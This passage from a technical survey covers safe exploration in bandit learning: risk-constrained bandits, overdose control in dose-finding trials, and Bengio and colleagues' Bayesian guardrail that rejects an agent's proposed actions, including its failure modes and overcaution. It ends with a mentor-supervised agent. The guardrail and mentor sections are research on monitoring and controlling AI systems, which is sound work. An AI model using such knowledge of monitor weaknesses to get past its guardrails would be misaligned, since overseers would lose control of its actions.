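so $w$ can be at most 0.0625. Once the data show that the unknown action pays at least 0.3, the permitted weight rises to a third. If the floor were equal to the baseline, the learner could not take even the first step on this argument.

The algorithm explores with such mixtures, starting from whichever safe arm has the highest lower confidence bound. It plays the arm that looks best only when that arm's lower bound is above the floor. Its regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}\log T$, which is close to the best possible rate without the floor. But small steps slow learning because, if the noise in each observation stays the same, a step of one sixteenth takes 256 times as many pulls as a full step to measure the new action's effect as precisely.

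Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, give risk its own unknown vector $\nu$ and require $\langle x,\nu\rangle \le \rho$ in every round. The action of doing nothing, with zero risk, serves as the starting point. The learner uses Thompson sampling for the reward vector only. For risk it keeps a region of vectors that contains the true one with high probability, and it permits an action only if every vector in the region puts it under the limit. With $\hat\nu$ as the current estimate, this comes to

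$$\langle x,\hat\nu\rangle + \beta_t\,\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}} \le \rho,$$

where the second term is the uncertainty about the action's risk, and it is larger in directions the learner has tried less. Suppose risk is simply the dose times an unknown slope, and the limit is 0.1. If the learner knows only that the slope is at most 1, it can give a dose of 0.1. If the data narrow the slope to between 0.15 and 0.25, it can give 0.4. A later part of the literature applies the same kind of worst-case check to the hypotheses in a posterior.

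The restriction interferes with exploration because the best safe action may lie outside the permitted set for a long time. Moradipari and colleagues compensate by widening the spread of the reward draws by a factor of $1 + 2LS/\rho$, where $L$ bounds the size of actions, $S$ bounds the size of the unknown vectors, and $\rho$ is the safety limit. When $L$ and $S$ are both 1 and $\rho$ is 0.1, the factor is 21. Regret then grows with $T$ at the same rate as for linear Thompson sampling without a safety limit, but the factor multiplies the regret bound. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, averaged over 20 problems, regret was of the same order as for a learner that knew the true safe set from the start.

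Gangrade and Saligrama also draw the constraints at random, mainly because this greatly reduces the computation in each round. When the constraints are drawn independently, any one of them can rule out a good action, and in small experiments useful choices became rarer as the number of constraints grew. They instead use a single random vector, which they add to the reward estimate and subtract from every risk estimate, so a draw that makes an action look more rewarding also makes it look safer. The random draw gives no protection, and the resulting action may well be unsafe, so the algorithm then moves it back towards the known safe action until a confidence bound puts its risk below the limit.

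The algorithm's regret bound contains the factor $1 + \Delta/\Gamma$, where $\Delta$ is how much lower the safe action's reward is than the best action's, and $\Gamma$ is how far the safe action's risk is below the limit. With $\Delta$ at 0.5, the factor is 6 when $\Gamma$ is 0.1 and 51 when $\Gamma$ is 0.01. A safe action close to the limit leaves little room to explore. Another version of the algorithm needs no safe action, but its total excess risk can grow as fast as roughly $\sqrt{T}$.

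### When the average is under the limit and the patient is not

The limits in these papers apply to an arm's mean risk. If harm either happens or does not, the mean is the probability of harm, and a limit of 0.1 permits an arm that harms one patient in ten. For a graded harm, such as a toxicity level, the mean conceals more. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, therefore limit the cost that actually occurs. In their model a patient with features $X$ receives a dose $a$ between 0 and 1, and the cost is

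$$C = g(a)\,\big(c(X) + \xi\big),$$

where $g$ is a known increasing function, $c(X)$ is the patient's mean cost at full dose, and $\xi$ is noise. A higher dose raises both the average cost and its spread. To keep the cost under $\rho$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough that

$$g(a)\left(c(X) + \kappa\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\right) \le \rho,$$

where $\kappa$ bounds the spread of the noise.

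Suppose $g(a) = a$, the mean cost at full dose is 0.4, the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the limit is 0.5. A rule that limits only the mean cost permits the full dose, even though 31 percent of patients would exceed the limit at that dose. With $\delta$ at 0.01, the stricter rule permits about half the dose. In the paper's synthetic experiments, a method that limited only the expected cost exceeded the limit in 13 to 24 percent of rounds, depending on the limit, while the paper's method exceeded it in 0.02 percent.

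Their regret bound compares the learner with a policy under the same strict rule, so it doesn't count the benefit that patients lose through lower doses. In the model, dividing the observed cost by $g(a)$ recovers $c(X) + \xi$ exactly, so a tiny dose reveals as much as a full one, which would be true of few real drugs. The method uses confidence bounds, and Dragazis and Pacchiano list a Bayesian version as an open problem.

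### A limit under the learner's own beliefs

A Bayesian learner can also apply the limit to its own expectations. Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety*, do this for arms whose rewards are fixed but unknown, so one pull reveals everything about an arm. The learner knows the prior for each arm and has a safe arm that always pays 0. In each round it chooses a portfolio, a set of probabilities $p(a)$ with which to pull each arm. The portfolio is safe if

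$$\sum_a p(a)\,\mathbb{E}[X(a)\mid \text{data}] \ge 0,$$

where $X(a)$ is the arm's reward. The learner can check this condition by calculation, so it can meet it in every round without exception. Confidence-bound methods offer only high probability, but their promise is about the arm's true risk, while this one is about the learner's beliefs.

In the paper's main example, four arms have prior means of 2, 1, −1 and −2. The learner may not pull the third arm alone, but it can pull the first with probability 1/3 and the third with probability 2/3, because the expected total is zero. The two arms with positive means therefore let the learner explore the other two. If it tries the promising arms first and both turn out to be negative, it has nothing left to offset the others and must take the safe arm forever, even if one of the untried arms is excellent.

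Bahar and colleagues' algorithm mixes a promising arm with the least bad of the unpromising ones, giving the unpromising arm as much probability as the condition allows. Once it finds an arm with a positive reward, it can use that arm repeatedly to offset the expected losses from exploring the rest. If that reward is 2, it can pull an arm with an expected payoff of −2 in half of the rounds. They prove that the algorithm is optimal in the long run if the unpromising arms can be ranked so that each is at least as likely as the next to exceed any given payoff. The order of pairing doesn't affect how far exploration gets. Even if every reward is negative, the learner in the example tries all four arms with probability 1/2, whichever promising and unpromising arms it pairs, as long as it gives the unpromising one the largest safe probability. If it pulls the two promising arms alone first, the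 probability of trying all four is zero.

However, this guarantee holds only before the arm is randomly chosen. Two times in three, the person in that round gets an arm that the learner expects to be worse than the safe one. Chen and colleagues object to limits on mixtures for this reason. In the simulation where their own algorithm pulled the unsafe arm about 550 times, two methods that only had to keep a mixture or an overall average under the limit pulled it at least 8,000 times.

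The limit also still applies to an expected value. An arm that pays 20 with probability 0.99 and −1,000 with probability 0.01 has an expected payoff of 9.8, so the learner may pull it without mixing it with other arms. Bahar and colleagues suggest replacing $X(a)$ with a function that gives losses more weight, which again requires someone to decide how bad each loss is.

### Overdose control in cancer trials

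Babb, Rogatko and Zacks (1998) proposed escalation with overdose control for early dose-finding trials in cancer, where researchers look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. Their method caps the posterior probability that a patient's dose is above that level.

Suppose the highest tolerable dose is 100, 200, 300 or 400 mg, with prior probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the probability of an overdose is capped at 0.25. The probability that 300 mg is an overdose is 0.3, so the first patient gets 200 mg. Suppose also that the probability of a severe reaction at 200 mg is 0.6, 0.33, 0.2 or 0.1 in these four cases, respectively. If the patient has no reaction, the probability that 300 mg is an overdose falls to 0.22, and the next patient gets 300 mg. If the patient does react, the probability that 200 mg is an overdose rises from 0.10 to 0.27, and the next patient gets 100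 mg.

Chen and colleagues' Bayesian algorithm permits an arm until its probability of being safe is almost zero, while overdose control with this cap requires a probability of at least 75 percent before anyone receives the dose. Patients can still move up to doses that start out below 75 percent, because when a patient tolerates 200 mg, the estimated probability that 300 mg is safe also rises.

This assumes that risk rises with dose, which is reasonable for one drug but does not help compare several drugs. Even for one drug, the data may not show this pattern. In the arthritis trial, more patients had infections at 25 mg than at 75 or 150 mg. The cap also limits the chance of an overdose, which is different from the chance of harm. Averaged over the four hypotheses, the first patient in the example has a 23 percent chance of a severe reaction, although the chance that the dose is too high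 is only 10 percent.

### Losses that add up to ruin

When gains in some rounds can make up for losses in others, a limit on each round may be stricter than necessary. The conservative bandits that Khezeli and Bitar describe for comparison require only that total expected reward stay above a set fraction of what the baseline arm would have earned. If the baseline has an expected reward of 0.6 per round and the fraction is 90 percent, a learner that has played it for a thousand rounds may then play an arm with zero reward for 111 rounds in a row. An investor could accept this, but it would be bad for patients if each round were a different person's treatment.

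In the survival bandit of Riou and colleagues, where play ends when the budget runs out, how dangerous an arm is depends on the balance. A player who keeps pulling an arm that wins 1 in 60 percent of pulls and loses 1 in the rest is ruined with probability

$$\left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^{B},$$

where $B$ is the starting budget. This is 30 percent for a budget of 3 and 0.03 percent for a budget of 20. Suppose a learner with a budget of 20 loses 10 while finding out which arm is best. It has survived, but its probability of later ruin has gone up to 1.7 percent, more than fifty times what it was. A fixed limit on the risk of each arm misses this, because the arm has not changed.

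### The cost of proving safety by trial

Pulling an unfamiliar arm until its record proves it safe is itself dangerous. Suppose an arm does harm at an unknown rate, the prior is Beta(1,1), and the learner wants to be 95 percent sure that the rate is below 0.001. After $n$ harmless pulls the posterior is Beta$(1, n+1)$, and the probability that the rate is below $p$ is

$$1 - (1-p)^{\,n+1}.$$

With $p = 0.001$, this first reaches 0.95 after 2,994 harmless pulls. If the true rate is exactly 0.001, the probability that 2,994 pulls cause at least one harm is $1 - 0.999^{2994}$, or about 95 percent.

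The two numbers agree because they come from almost the same formula. A run of harmless pulls is strong evidence against a given harm rate only because an arm with that rate would probably have done harm by then. A different limit changes the number of pulls but hardly affects the chance of harm.

| Limit on the harm rate | Harmless pulls needed | Chance of at least one harm if the true rate equals the limit | The same if the true rate is a tenth of the limit |
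|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28 | 95% | 25% |
| 0.01 | 298 | 95% | 26% |
| 0.001 | 2,994 | 95% | 26% |
| 0.0001 | 29,955 | 95% | 26% |

So even an arm ten times safer than required has about a one in four chance of doing harm while it is being tested. If it does harm once, the learner needs about 4,740 pulls in total to reach the same confidence. This may be acceptable if the harm is minor, but if the harm is catastrophic, the test can cause the catastrophe it was meant to rule out.

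A more informative prior shortens the test. Starting from Beta(1,1), 2,000 harmless pulls would produce a Beta(1,2001) posterior, so a learner that uses Beta(1,2001) as its prior needs only 994 more. If the arm's true rate of harm is 0.001, the chance of harm during the test falls from 95 to 63 percent. But if nobody made those 2,000 pulls, two thirds of the learner's evidence is assumed.

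## Forbidding an arm when a plausible hypothesis says it is harmful

When an arm is too dangerous to test, a learner can still work out how much harm it would do under each hypothesis the data have not ruled out. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use this idea to build a rule for rejecting arms and prove limits on how often the rule can go wrong.

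In their scheme, an agent proposes an action and a separate guardrail checks it. The guardrail estimates the probability that the action will do harm and rejects it if the estimate exceeds a threshold $C$. They intended the scheme for AI systems. Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that tests of an AI system are spot checks, so a system that passes them may still be dangerous in a situation that nobody tested. A guardrail would check every action when the system proposes it. The mathematics also applies to any other learner with a posterior, and the paper's experiment is a bandit.

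Harm is a yes-or-no event, with $H = 1$ when harm occurs. Each hypothesis must assign a probability to each possible observation and a probability of harm to each arm. Hypotheses can also differ in what counts as harm. If the designer wants to avoid "serious side effects" but hasn't said whether a week of nausea is serious, one hypothesis can include it and another can exclude it, and the posterior assigns probability to both readings.

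### What an average can hide

The posterior predictive harm probability, which averages the harm probability over all hypotheses weighted by the posterior, can be low even when a plausible hypothesis says an action is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a committee of wise people whose different theories of the world all fit the data equally well. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. If nine of ten members put the risk of an action at 0.001 and the tenth puts it at 0.5, the average is about 0.05. A guardrail with $C$ at 0.1 then permits the action, even though it does harm half the time if the tenth member is right.

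Whichever committee member is right, the true risk in the learner's particular world can't be above the committee's highest estimate, but it can be above the average. The average is correct in the sense that someone who dealt with many such committees, with each member equally likely to be right, would see harm in about 5 percent of cases.

A guardrail that forbids an action whenever any conceivable hypothesis predicts disaster would forbid every action, because there is always such a hypothesis. So the guardrail must also depend on how plausible each hypothesis is. Suppose a doctor is considering a new drug for a patient and has four hypotheses about it.

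| Hypothesis | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug is safe | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| It causes a rare reaction | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| It interacts with the patient's other medicine | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| The batch is contaminated | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 |

The products add up to an average risk of 0.0616. Almost all of that comes from the interaction and contamination hypotheses, which together have a posterior probability of only 0.10. If the drug interacts with the other medicine, the true risk is eight times the average.

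### Independent data

In the simplest setting, every observation comes from the same distribution, regardless of earlier results. This holds in a trial that assigns patients to drugs with fixed probabilities, but not when a learner uses earlier results to choose the next drug.

Let $w_t(i)$ be the posterior weight of hypothesis $i$ after $t$ observations, and let $i^*$ be the true hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues assume that the set of hypotheses is finite or countably infinite, that no two hypotheses make identical predictions about the data, and that the true one has positive prior weight. Then, with probability 1, the weight of the true hypothesis converges to 1, so from some round $N$ onwards it has the highest weight.

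The result rests on an older theorem that the posterior converges to the truth with probability 1 if the true hypothesis is sampled from the learner's prior. If convergence could fail for a particular hypothesis with positive prior weight, there would be a positive probability of sampling that hypothesis and failing to converge, which contradicts the theorem. This step needs every hypothesis to have positive weight, so it does not work for a continuous prior.

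Evidence for the true hypothesis accumulates faster when the rival hypothesis differs more from it. Each observation raises the log odds of the truth over a rival by an average of $d(\text{truth}\,\|\,\text{rival})$, the divergence that appeared earlier in the count of unsafe pulls. If a drug harms half of all patients and the rival hypothesis is that it harms 1 percent, the average increase per patient is about 1.6, which multiplies the odds by about five. If the true rate is 1.1 percent and the rival's is 1 percent, the average increase over 20,000 patients multiplies the odds by less than three.

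For the guardrail, let $p_t(i,a)$ be the probability that arm $a$ does harm under hypothesis $i$. The cautious hypothesis $\hat\imath$ is the one with the largest product $w_t(i)\,p_t(i,a)$. In the drug example this is the interaction, with a product of 0.04. The bound for independent data is that, for every $t \ge N$,

$$p_t(i^*,a) \;\le\; p_t(\hat\imath,a).$$

The proof uses the fact that $\hat\imath$ has the largest product, so $w_t(\hat\imath)\,p_t(\hat\imath,a)$ is at least $w_t(i^*)\,p_t(i^*,a)$. From round $N$ onwards, the true hypothesis $i^*$ has at least as much weight as $\hat\imath$, so the harm probability under $\hat\imath$ must be at least as high as under $i^*$.

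In the drug example, the cautious estimate is 0.5. This is a valid upper bound if the drug is safe, causes a rare reaction or interacts with the other medicine. If the batch is contaminated, the true risk is 0.9 and the estimate is too low. This is consistent with the theorem, because the true hypothesis does not yet have the highest weight and round $N$ has not arrived. The learner cannot tell when round $N$ arrives. From then on, the hypothesis with the highest weight is the true one, and the learner could use its harm probability. Looking for a cautious hypothesis therefore helps mainly in the earlier rounds, for which this theorem gives no guarantee.

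The product rule can also reject the safest arms. Suppose an arm never does harm, but under a single rival hypothesis it does harm half the time, and both hypotheses have the same prior weight. After a hundred harmless pulls, the rival's weight is about $2^{-100}$. Its product is still positive, while the true hypothesis's product is exactly zero, so the rule picks the rival and rejects the arm forever. With the same rival, an arm with a true risk of 0.001 would pass after nine harmless pulls. A designer could prevent this by giving every arm at least a tiny probability of harm under every hypothesis.

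### Data that depend on the learner's own choices

In a bandit, what the learner sees next depends on which arm it pulls, and its choice of arm depends on what it has already seen. As a result, the posterior may never converge to the truth. Bengio and colleagues prove that the weight of the true hypothesis is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior weight, which is weaker than convergence but still enough for a guardrail.

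The proof follows the reciprocal of that weight, $W_t = 1/w_t(i^*)$, which is large when the learner has almost given up on the truth. Let $q_i(z)$ be the probability of the next observation $z$ under hypothesis $i$, given everything so far, and let $m(z) = \sum_i w_t(i)\,q_i(z)$ be the learner's averaged prediction. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of the true hypothesis by $q_{i^*}(z)/m(z)$, so

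$$W_{t+1} = W_t\,\frac{m(z)}{q_{i^*}(z)}.$$

To find the expected value of $W_{t+1}$, multiply this by the true probability of each observation, $q_{i^*}(z)$, and add up. The true probability cancels, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[W_{t+1}] = W_t \sum_z m(z) \;\le\; W_t .$$

The sum covers only observations that are possible under the truth, and probabilities add up to at most 1. A quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value is called a supermartingale. The calculation does not require the observations to be independent or limit how the learner picks its arms.

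The drug from the start of the report, which causes a serious reaction either in half of patients or in 1 percent, is a numerical example of this cancellation. Suppose the bad case is true and has a prior probability of 0.10, so the reciprocal $W_0$ is 10. If the first patient reacts, the probability of the bad case rises to about 0.85 and the reciprocal falls to 1.18. If the patient does not react, the probability falls to about 0.053 and the reciprocal rises to 18.82. Each outcome has a true probability of one half, so the expected reciprocal after the first patient is the average of 1.18 and 18.82, which is still 10.

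Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a nonnegative supermartingale has at most a 1 in $k$ chance of ever reaching $k$ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues explain why by treating $W_t$ as the price of a stock that is never expected to rise, so nobody can expect to make money by holding it. If the price had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever growing twentyfold, someone who bought the stock and waited to sell it at that point would make a profit on average, which contradicts this.

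Setting $k = 1/\delta$ gives the central result. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$w_t(i^*) \;\ge\; \delta\, w_0(i^*) \quad\text{for every } t .$$

In the drug example with $\delta = 0.05$, the probability of the bad case should therefore have at most a 5 percent chance of ever falling below 0.005. Five patients in a row without a reaction would push it below that level, and the chance of such a run is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. Longer sequences that include a reaction add very little to that chance.

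No general bound can do much better. In an example from the paper, the first observation is a 1 with probability $\delta$ under the true hypothesis and probability 1 under a rival. If $\delta$ is 0.05 and the true hypothesis has prior weight 0.01, there is a 5 percent chance that the first observation is a 1 and lowers that weight to about 0.0005, a twentieth of what it was. The weight then never changes, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions about all later observations.

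A limit on harm follows at once. The true harm probability equals the product for the true hypothesis divided by its weight. The product can't exceed the largest one, and the weight is probably at least $\delta\,w_0(i^*)$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all rounds and all arms,

$$p_t(i^*,a) \;\le\; \max_i \frac{w_t(i)\,p_t(i,a)}{\delta\,w_0(i^*)}.$$

Bengio and colleagues call this the weak bound. If the four drug hypotheses have equal prior weights of 0.25 and $\delta$ is 0.05, the weak bound on the drug's risk is 0.04/0.0125, or 3.2. This bound gives no information, since every probability is at most 1.

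### The plausible set

A stronger bound comes from leaving out hypotheses with too little weight and taking the worst case among the others. Rank the hypotheses from the highest weight to the lowest. The plausible set contains the hypothesis in place $n$ if

$$w_{(n)} \;\ge\; \alpha \sum_{m \le n} w_{(m)},$$

that is, if it holds at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The set always contains the top hypothesis. For any $\alpha$ above zero it is also finite, even if the full list of hypotheses is endless, because each new member raises the combined weight by a factor of at least $1/(1-\alpha)$ and the total can't exceed 1.

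The guardrail rejects an arm if its harm probability exceeds $C$ under any hypothesis in the set. If $\alpha < \delta\,w_0(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$p_t(i^*,a) \;\le\; \max_{i \,\in\, \text{plausible set}} p_t(i,a) \quad\text{for every round } t \text{ and arm } a .$$

This follows from the central result. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true hypothesis always has a weight above $\alpha$. A combined weight is never more than 1, so any hypothesis with a weight above $\alpha$ belongs to the set. When the true hypothesis is in the set, the worst case over the set is at least as bad as the truth.

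In the drug example, the choice of $\alpha$ determines whether the set includes the interaction. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the interaction would need a weight of at least 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098, but it has only 0.08, so the set contains only the two mildest hypotheses. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, the interaction needs a weight of only 0.049, so the set includes it. The last column gives the confidence that the theorem would provide if the four hypotheses had equal prior weights.

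| Rule | Hypotheses that count | Estimated risk | Decision with C = 0.05 | Guaranteed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | All, by weight | 0.0616 | Reject | None |
| Plausible set, α = 0.1 | Safe, rare reaction | 0.01 | Permit | Just under 60% |
| Plausible set, α = 0.05 | Also interaction | 0.5 | Reject | Just under 80% |
| Plausible set, α = 0.01 | All four | 0.9 | Reject | Just under 96% |

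With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the set rule is less strict than the average it was meant to improve on. It permits a drug that the average would reject, because the set drops interaction and contamination while the average gives them some weight. The average can exceed the set's worst case by at most the combined weight of the dropped hypotheses, which is 0.10 here but can be much larger when many hypotheses have similar weights. A designer who wants a rule at least as strict as the average can reject an arm if either estimate exceeds $C$.

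To choose $\alpha$, the designer needs to know the prior weight of the true hypothesis, but not which hypothesis is true. This is easy when all hypotheses have equal prior weight. Otherwise, the designer can choose $\alpha$ and $\delta$ and then work out which hypotheses the theorem would cover if they were true. With $\alpha$ at 0.0001 and $\delta$ at 0.05, the theorem gives its guarantee only when the true hypothesis has a prior weight above 0.002.

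The theorem also does not apply directly to the Beta priors of ordinary Bayesian bandits, because a continuous prior gives probability zero to each exact success rate. The designer would have to replace the continuous range with a list of rates. If the list contains a thousand equally likely harm rates for one arm, 95 percent confidence requires an $\alpha$ below 0.00005. For ten independent arms, each hypothesis combines one rate per arm, so there are $10^{30}$ hypotheses and $\alpha$ must be below $5 \times 10^{-32}$.

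### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a bandit with ten arms. Each arm has its own random list of ten bits, which the learner knows. A second random list of ten bits is hidden from the learner. An arm's mean reward is the number of positions where both its own list and the hidden one have a 1, and each reward is that mean plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Pulling an arm therefore gives evidence about every other arm that has a 1 in any of the same positions.

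The agent starts with equal weight on each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists. It chooses arms at random but favours those with high expected rewards, so an arm whose expected reward is one point higher is about 1.65 times as likely to be pulled. If a reward exceeds a threshold $E$, the bandit explodes and the agent dies. Otherwise, the episode lasts 25 pulls, or ends early if the guardrail rejects all ten arms.

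The threshold $E$ is the mean reward of the best arm, so the best arm explodes on half of its pulls. All the mean rewards are whole numbers, which leaves only a few possible levels of risk.

| Mean reward compared with the best arm | Chance of explosion per pull | Chance within 25 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5 | Almost 100% |
| 1 lower | 0.16 | 99% |
| 2 lower | 0.023 | 44% |
| 3 lower | 0.0013 | 3% |

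In this bandit, the arms with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous, so every guardrail that prevents deaths also reduces reward. Even with access to the hidden list, the learner could keep the risk per pull under 0.01 only by using arms whose rewards are at least three points below the best arm's.

The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes for different values of $C$. The first uses the product rule, although its assumptions fail here because the data are not independent and several hidden lists can predict the same rewards for all ten arms. The second takes the worst case over the plausible set, and the third uses the posterior average. The fourth uses the harm probability under the true hidden list, which the agent does not know, to show how well a guardrail could perform with full knowledge of that list.

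The cheating guardrail had no deaths when $C$ was small enough, but its death rate was moderately high at $C = 0.1$ because, as the table shows, that threshold permits arms that give two points less reward than the best one. An agent that pulled only those arms for a whole episode would have a 44 percent chance of dying.

The plausible-set guardrail's results also depend on $\alpha$. A lower $\alpha$ can only add hypotheses to the set, so the guardrail can only become stricter, with fewer deaths and less reward. Since each hidden list has a prior weight of 1/1024, the theorem gives 95 percent confidence only if $\alpha$ is below 0.05/1024, or about 0.00005. If $\alpha$ is 1/1024 or more, the theorem gives no confidence.

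At such a low $\alpha$, the guardrail rejects almost every action. Before the first pull, all 1,024 hidden lists are in the plausible set, including the list of all 1s. Suppose $E$ is 4 and the guardrail is given this number, but not the fact that it is the best arm's mean. The average and the worst case then depend only on the number of 1s in the arm's own list.

| Number of 1s in the arm's list | Average risk | Worst case over the set |
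|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.98 |

With $C$ at 0.1, the averaging guardrail permits arms with up to four 1s, or 38 percent of all possible lists. The set guardrail permits only arms with two or fewer, or about 5 percent, so many episodes would end before the first pull. The product rule permits the same arms as the set guardrail in this round, because when all weights are equal, the hypothesis with the highest harm probability has the largest product.

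The worst case is also far above the usual risk. An arm with four 1s typically matches the hidden list in two of those positions, so its true chance of explosion is 0.023 when $E$ is 4. The guaranteed bound is 0.5, more than twenty times as high.

The learner can pull an arm the guardrail permits to make other arms available, just as a small dose can make a larger one available in a linear bandit. Suppose an arm has two 1s and the hidden list has a 0 in both positions, so the arm's mean reward is 0. With typical results, it takes about nine pulls to rule out every hypothesis with a 1 in either position. An arm with four 1s that include those two positions is then permitted, because its mean reward can be at most 2. But those nine pulls take more than a third of the episode.

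A larger $\alpha$ avoids this strictness, but the first decisions then depend on how ties are broken. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 and 1,024 equal weights, the plausible set contains exactly ten hypotheses, and the definition allows ties to be broken in any order. If the guardrail ranks the hidden lists by counting upwards in binary, it starts with the list of all 0s, and none of the first ten has more than three 1s. With $E$ at 4 and $C$ at 0.1, it then permits seven out of eight random arms, including some whose risk the average guardrail would estimate at well above 0.1. A random order would make it much stricter.

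### Risk per pull and risk per episode

The threshold $C$ limits the risk of one pull. Bengio and colleagues point out that if every action in a 25-step episode has a harm probability of 0.1, the probability of dying at some point is

$$1 - (1-0.1)^{25} \approx 0.93 .$$

A guardrail can therefore work as designed, with a correct harm probability for every action, and still lose the agent in most episodes. To keep the risk over a 25-pull episode at 10 percent, $C$ has to be about 0.004, and to keep it at 1 percent, about 0.0004.

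The other source of error, $\delta$, does not grow with the number of pulls. The theorem covers every round at once, so the probability that the true hypothesis ever leaves the plausible set is at most $\delta$, however long the learner continues. The total probability of harm over $n$ pulls is at most

$$\delta + nC .$$

With $\delta = 0.05$ and $C = 0.001$, this bound is 7.5 percent for 25 pulls. For 1,000 pulls it exceeds 100 percent and is uninformative, although the posterior may be just as reliable.

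A limit per pull can also permit the arm that is more likely to do harm over many pulls and reject the one that is less likely to. Suppose that under every hypothesis the first arm does harm in 4 percent of pulls. For the second arm, hypotheses with a combined weight of 0.96 give a risk of zero, and one with a weight of 0.04 gives a risk of 1. The average risk of a single pull is 0.04 for both arms. Over 25 pulls, however, the learner's probability of at least one harm is 0.64 for the first arm and 0.04 for the second, because the second arm either does harm on its first pull or never does. With $C$ at 0.05 and $\alpha$ at 0.01, the guardrail permits the first arm in every round and always rejects the second.

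According to the learner's own beliefs, the opposite choice is better for a full episode. The defence of the rule is that the 0.04 may be wrong, and the guarantee is meant to hold whichever hypothesis is true.

The proof does not require $H$ to concern a single pull. The designer could define harm as an explosion at any point in the next 25 rounds, and $C$ would then limit the risk of the whole plan. Each hypothesis would have to predict what the agent will do in those rounds as well as how the arms behave.

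### What the guardrail has to compute

The exploding bandit has few enough hypotheses for a computer to check them all. The paper's theorems assume that the learner has a Bayesian oracle, which supplies exact posteriors and harm probabilities on demand. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, one of its authors describes the work as "maths plus some toy experiments". The author expects readers to object that obtaining the oracle is the hard part, and agrees with them. The author's stated aim is a safety case that contains proofs, which is less than a formal proof that a system is safe.

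Bengio hopes that neural networks can learn to estimate the posterior, and that the estimates will approach the true values as computing power increases. More computing power would then improve safety, whereas in most accounts of AI catastrophe the danger grows as systems become more powerful. A separate problem is how errors in the estimates would affect the guarantee.

Finding the plausible set is harder than estimating a posterior. To estimate an average, the learner can draw hypotheses at random, and a few hundred draws are often enough. But a worst case can depend on a single hypothesis with very little weight. If that weight is 0.0001, a thousand random draws have a 90 percent chance of missing the hypothesis. The guardrail would have to search deliberately for dangerous hypotheses before every action. Bengio and colleagues suggest methods that learn in advance where to look.

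A complete hypothesis about the real world would also be too large to handle. They suggest looking for limits that require only a partial explanation, like the short story people tell themselves about what could go wrong before they take a risk. They have not yet proved any such limit.

### When caution never ends

All of these results limit how far the guardrail can underestimate the risk but not how far it can overestimate it, so a guardrail that rejected everything would satisfy them all. Overcaution is the first open problem the paper lists. Bengio and colleagues note that some simple hypotheses may fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still wrongly predict that a safe action will cause harm.

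Such hypotheses survive because the learner never pulls a forbidden arm, so it never collects the evidence against them. Suppose the other arms provide no information about one arm, and a hypothesis with a weight of 0.01 gives that arm a harm probability of 0.5. If $\alpha$ is 0.001 and $C$ is 0.05, the guardrail rejects the arm forever.

A Bayes-optimal learner avoids an arm only if the expected loss outweighs the possible gain. With Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, that required a weight of 99 percent on disaster. A weight just above $\alpha$ is enough for the plausible-set guardrail to forbid the arm, however much the learner could gain from it.

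The guarantee also requires a smaller $\alpha$ as the prior becomes broader. It holds only if the true hypothesis has positive prior weight, which is a reason to include as many hypotheses as possible. With equal weights, however, doubling the number of hypotheses halves each one's weight, so $\alpha$ has to be half as large for the same confidence. If hypotheses with longer descriptions instead get less weight, and the true one needs 100 bits and has a weight of $2^{-100}$, then 95 percent confidence requires $\alpha$ to be below about $4 \times 10^{-32}$. A short, false hypothesis under which an untried arm is deadly can easily have more weight than that.

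Nobody has shown how to choose $\alpha$ and the prior so that the guarantee holds and the learner can still use most of the safe arms. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, so that the learner can get evidence about an arm without pulling it first.

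## Adding a large negative reward to the prior

A penalty that never occurs can still keep a learner away from an arm if the learner believes that it might occur. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) use this idea in an agent called Golden Handcuffs. Its true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also covers worlds in which the reward falls to −L, where L is a large number that the designer chooses. A mentor takes over whenever the predicted value of the learner's best plan is −1 or less. Mentors also take over at random times, with decreasing frequency, so the learner can see what unfamiliar arms do without trying them itself.

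The design is meant for reinforcement learners that might earn high rewards in a way nobody intended or thought to forbid. It does not require a list of forbidden actions.

### One arm and one imaginary disaster

Suppose the learner gives probability $q$ to the hypothesis that pulling a certain arm brings a reward of −L in that round and in every round after it. Ebtekar and Cohen measure value as a weighted average of future rewards, in which the reward $k$ rounds ahead has weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A reward of 1 in every round therefore has a value of 1, and −L in every round has a value of −L. If the hypothesis is false, the arm is worth at most 1, so its value is at most

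$$(1-q)\cdot 1 + q\cdot(-L) = 1-(L+1)\,q .$$

The predicted reward falls to −1 when the probability $q$ reaches $2/(L+1)$, which is 0.002 for $L = 999$. If the learner has no better option, the mentor then takes over. The prediction of −1 is certainly wrong, because true rewards are never negative, but it shows that the learner can't rule out a disaster.

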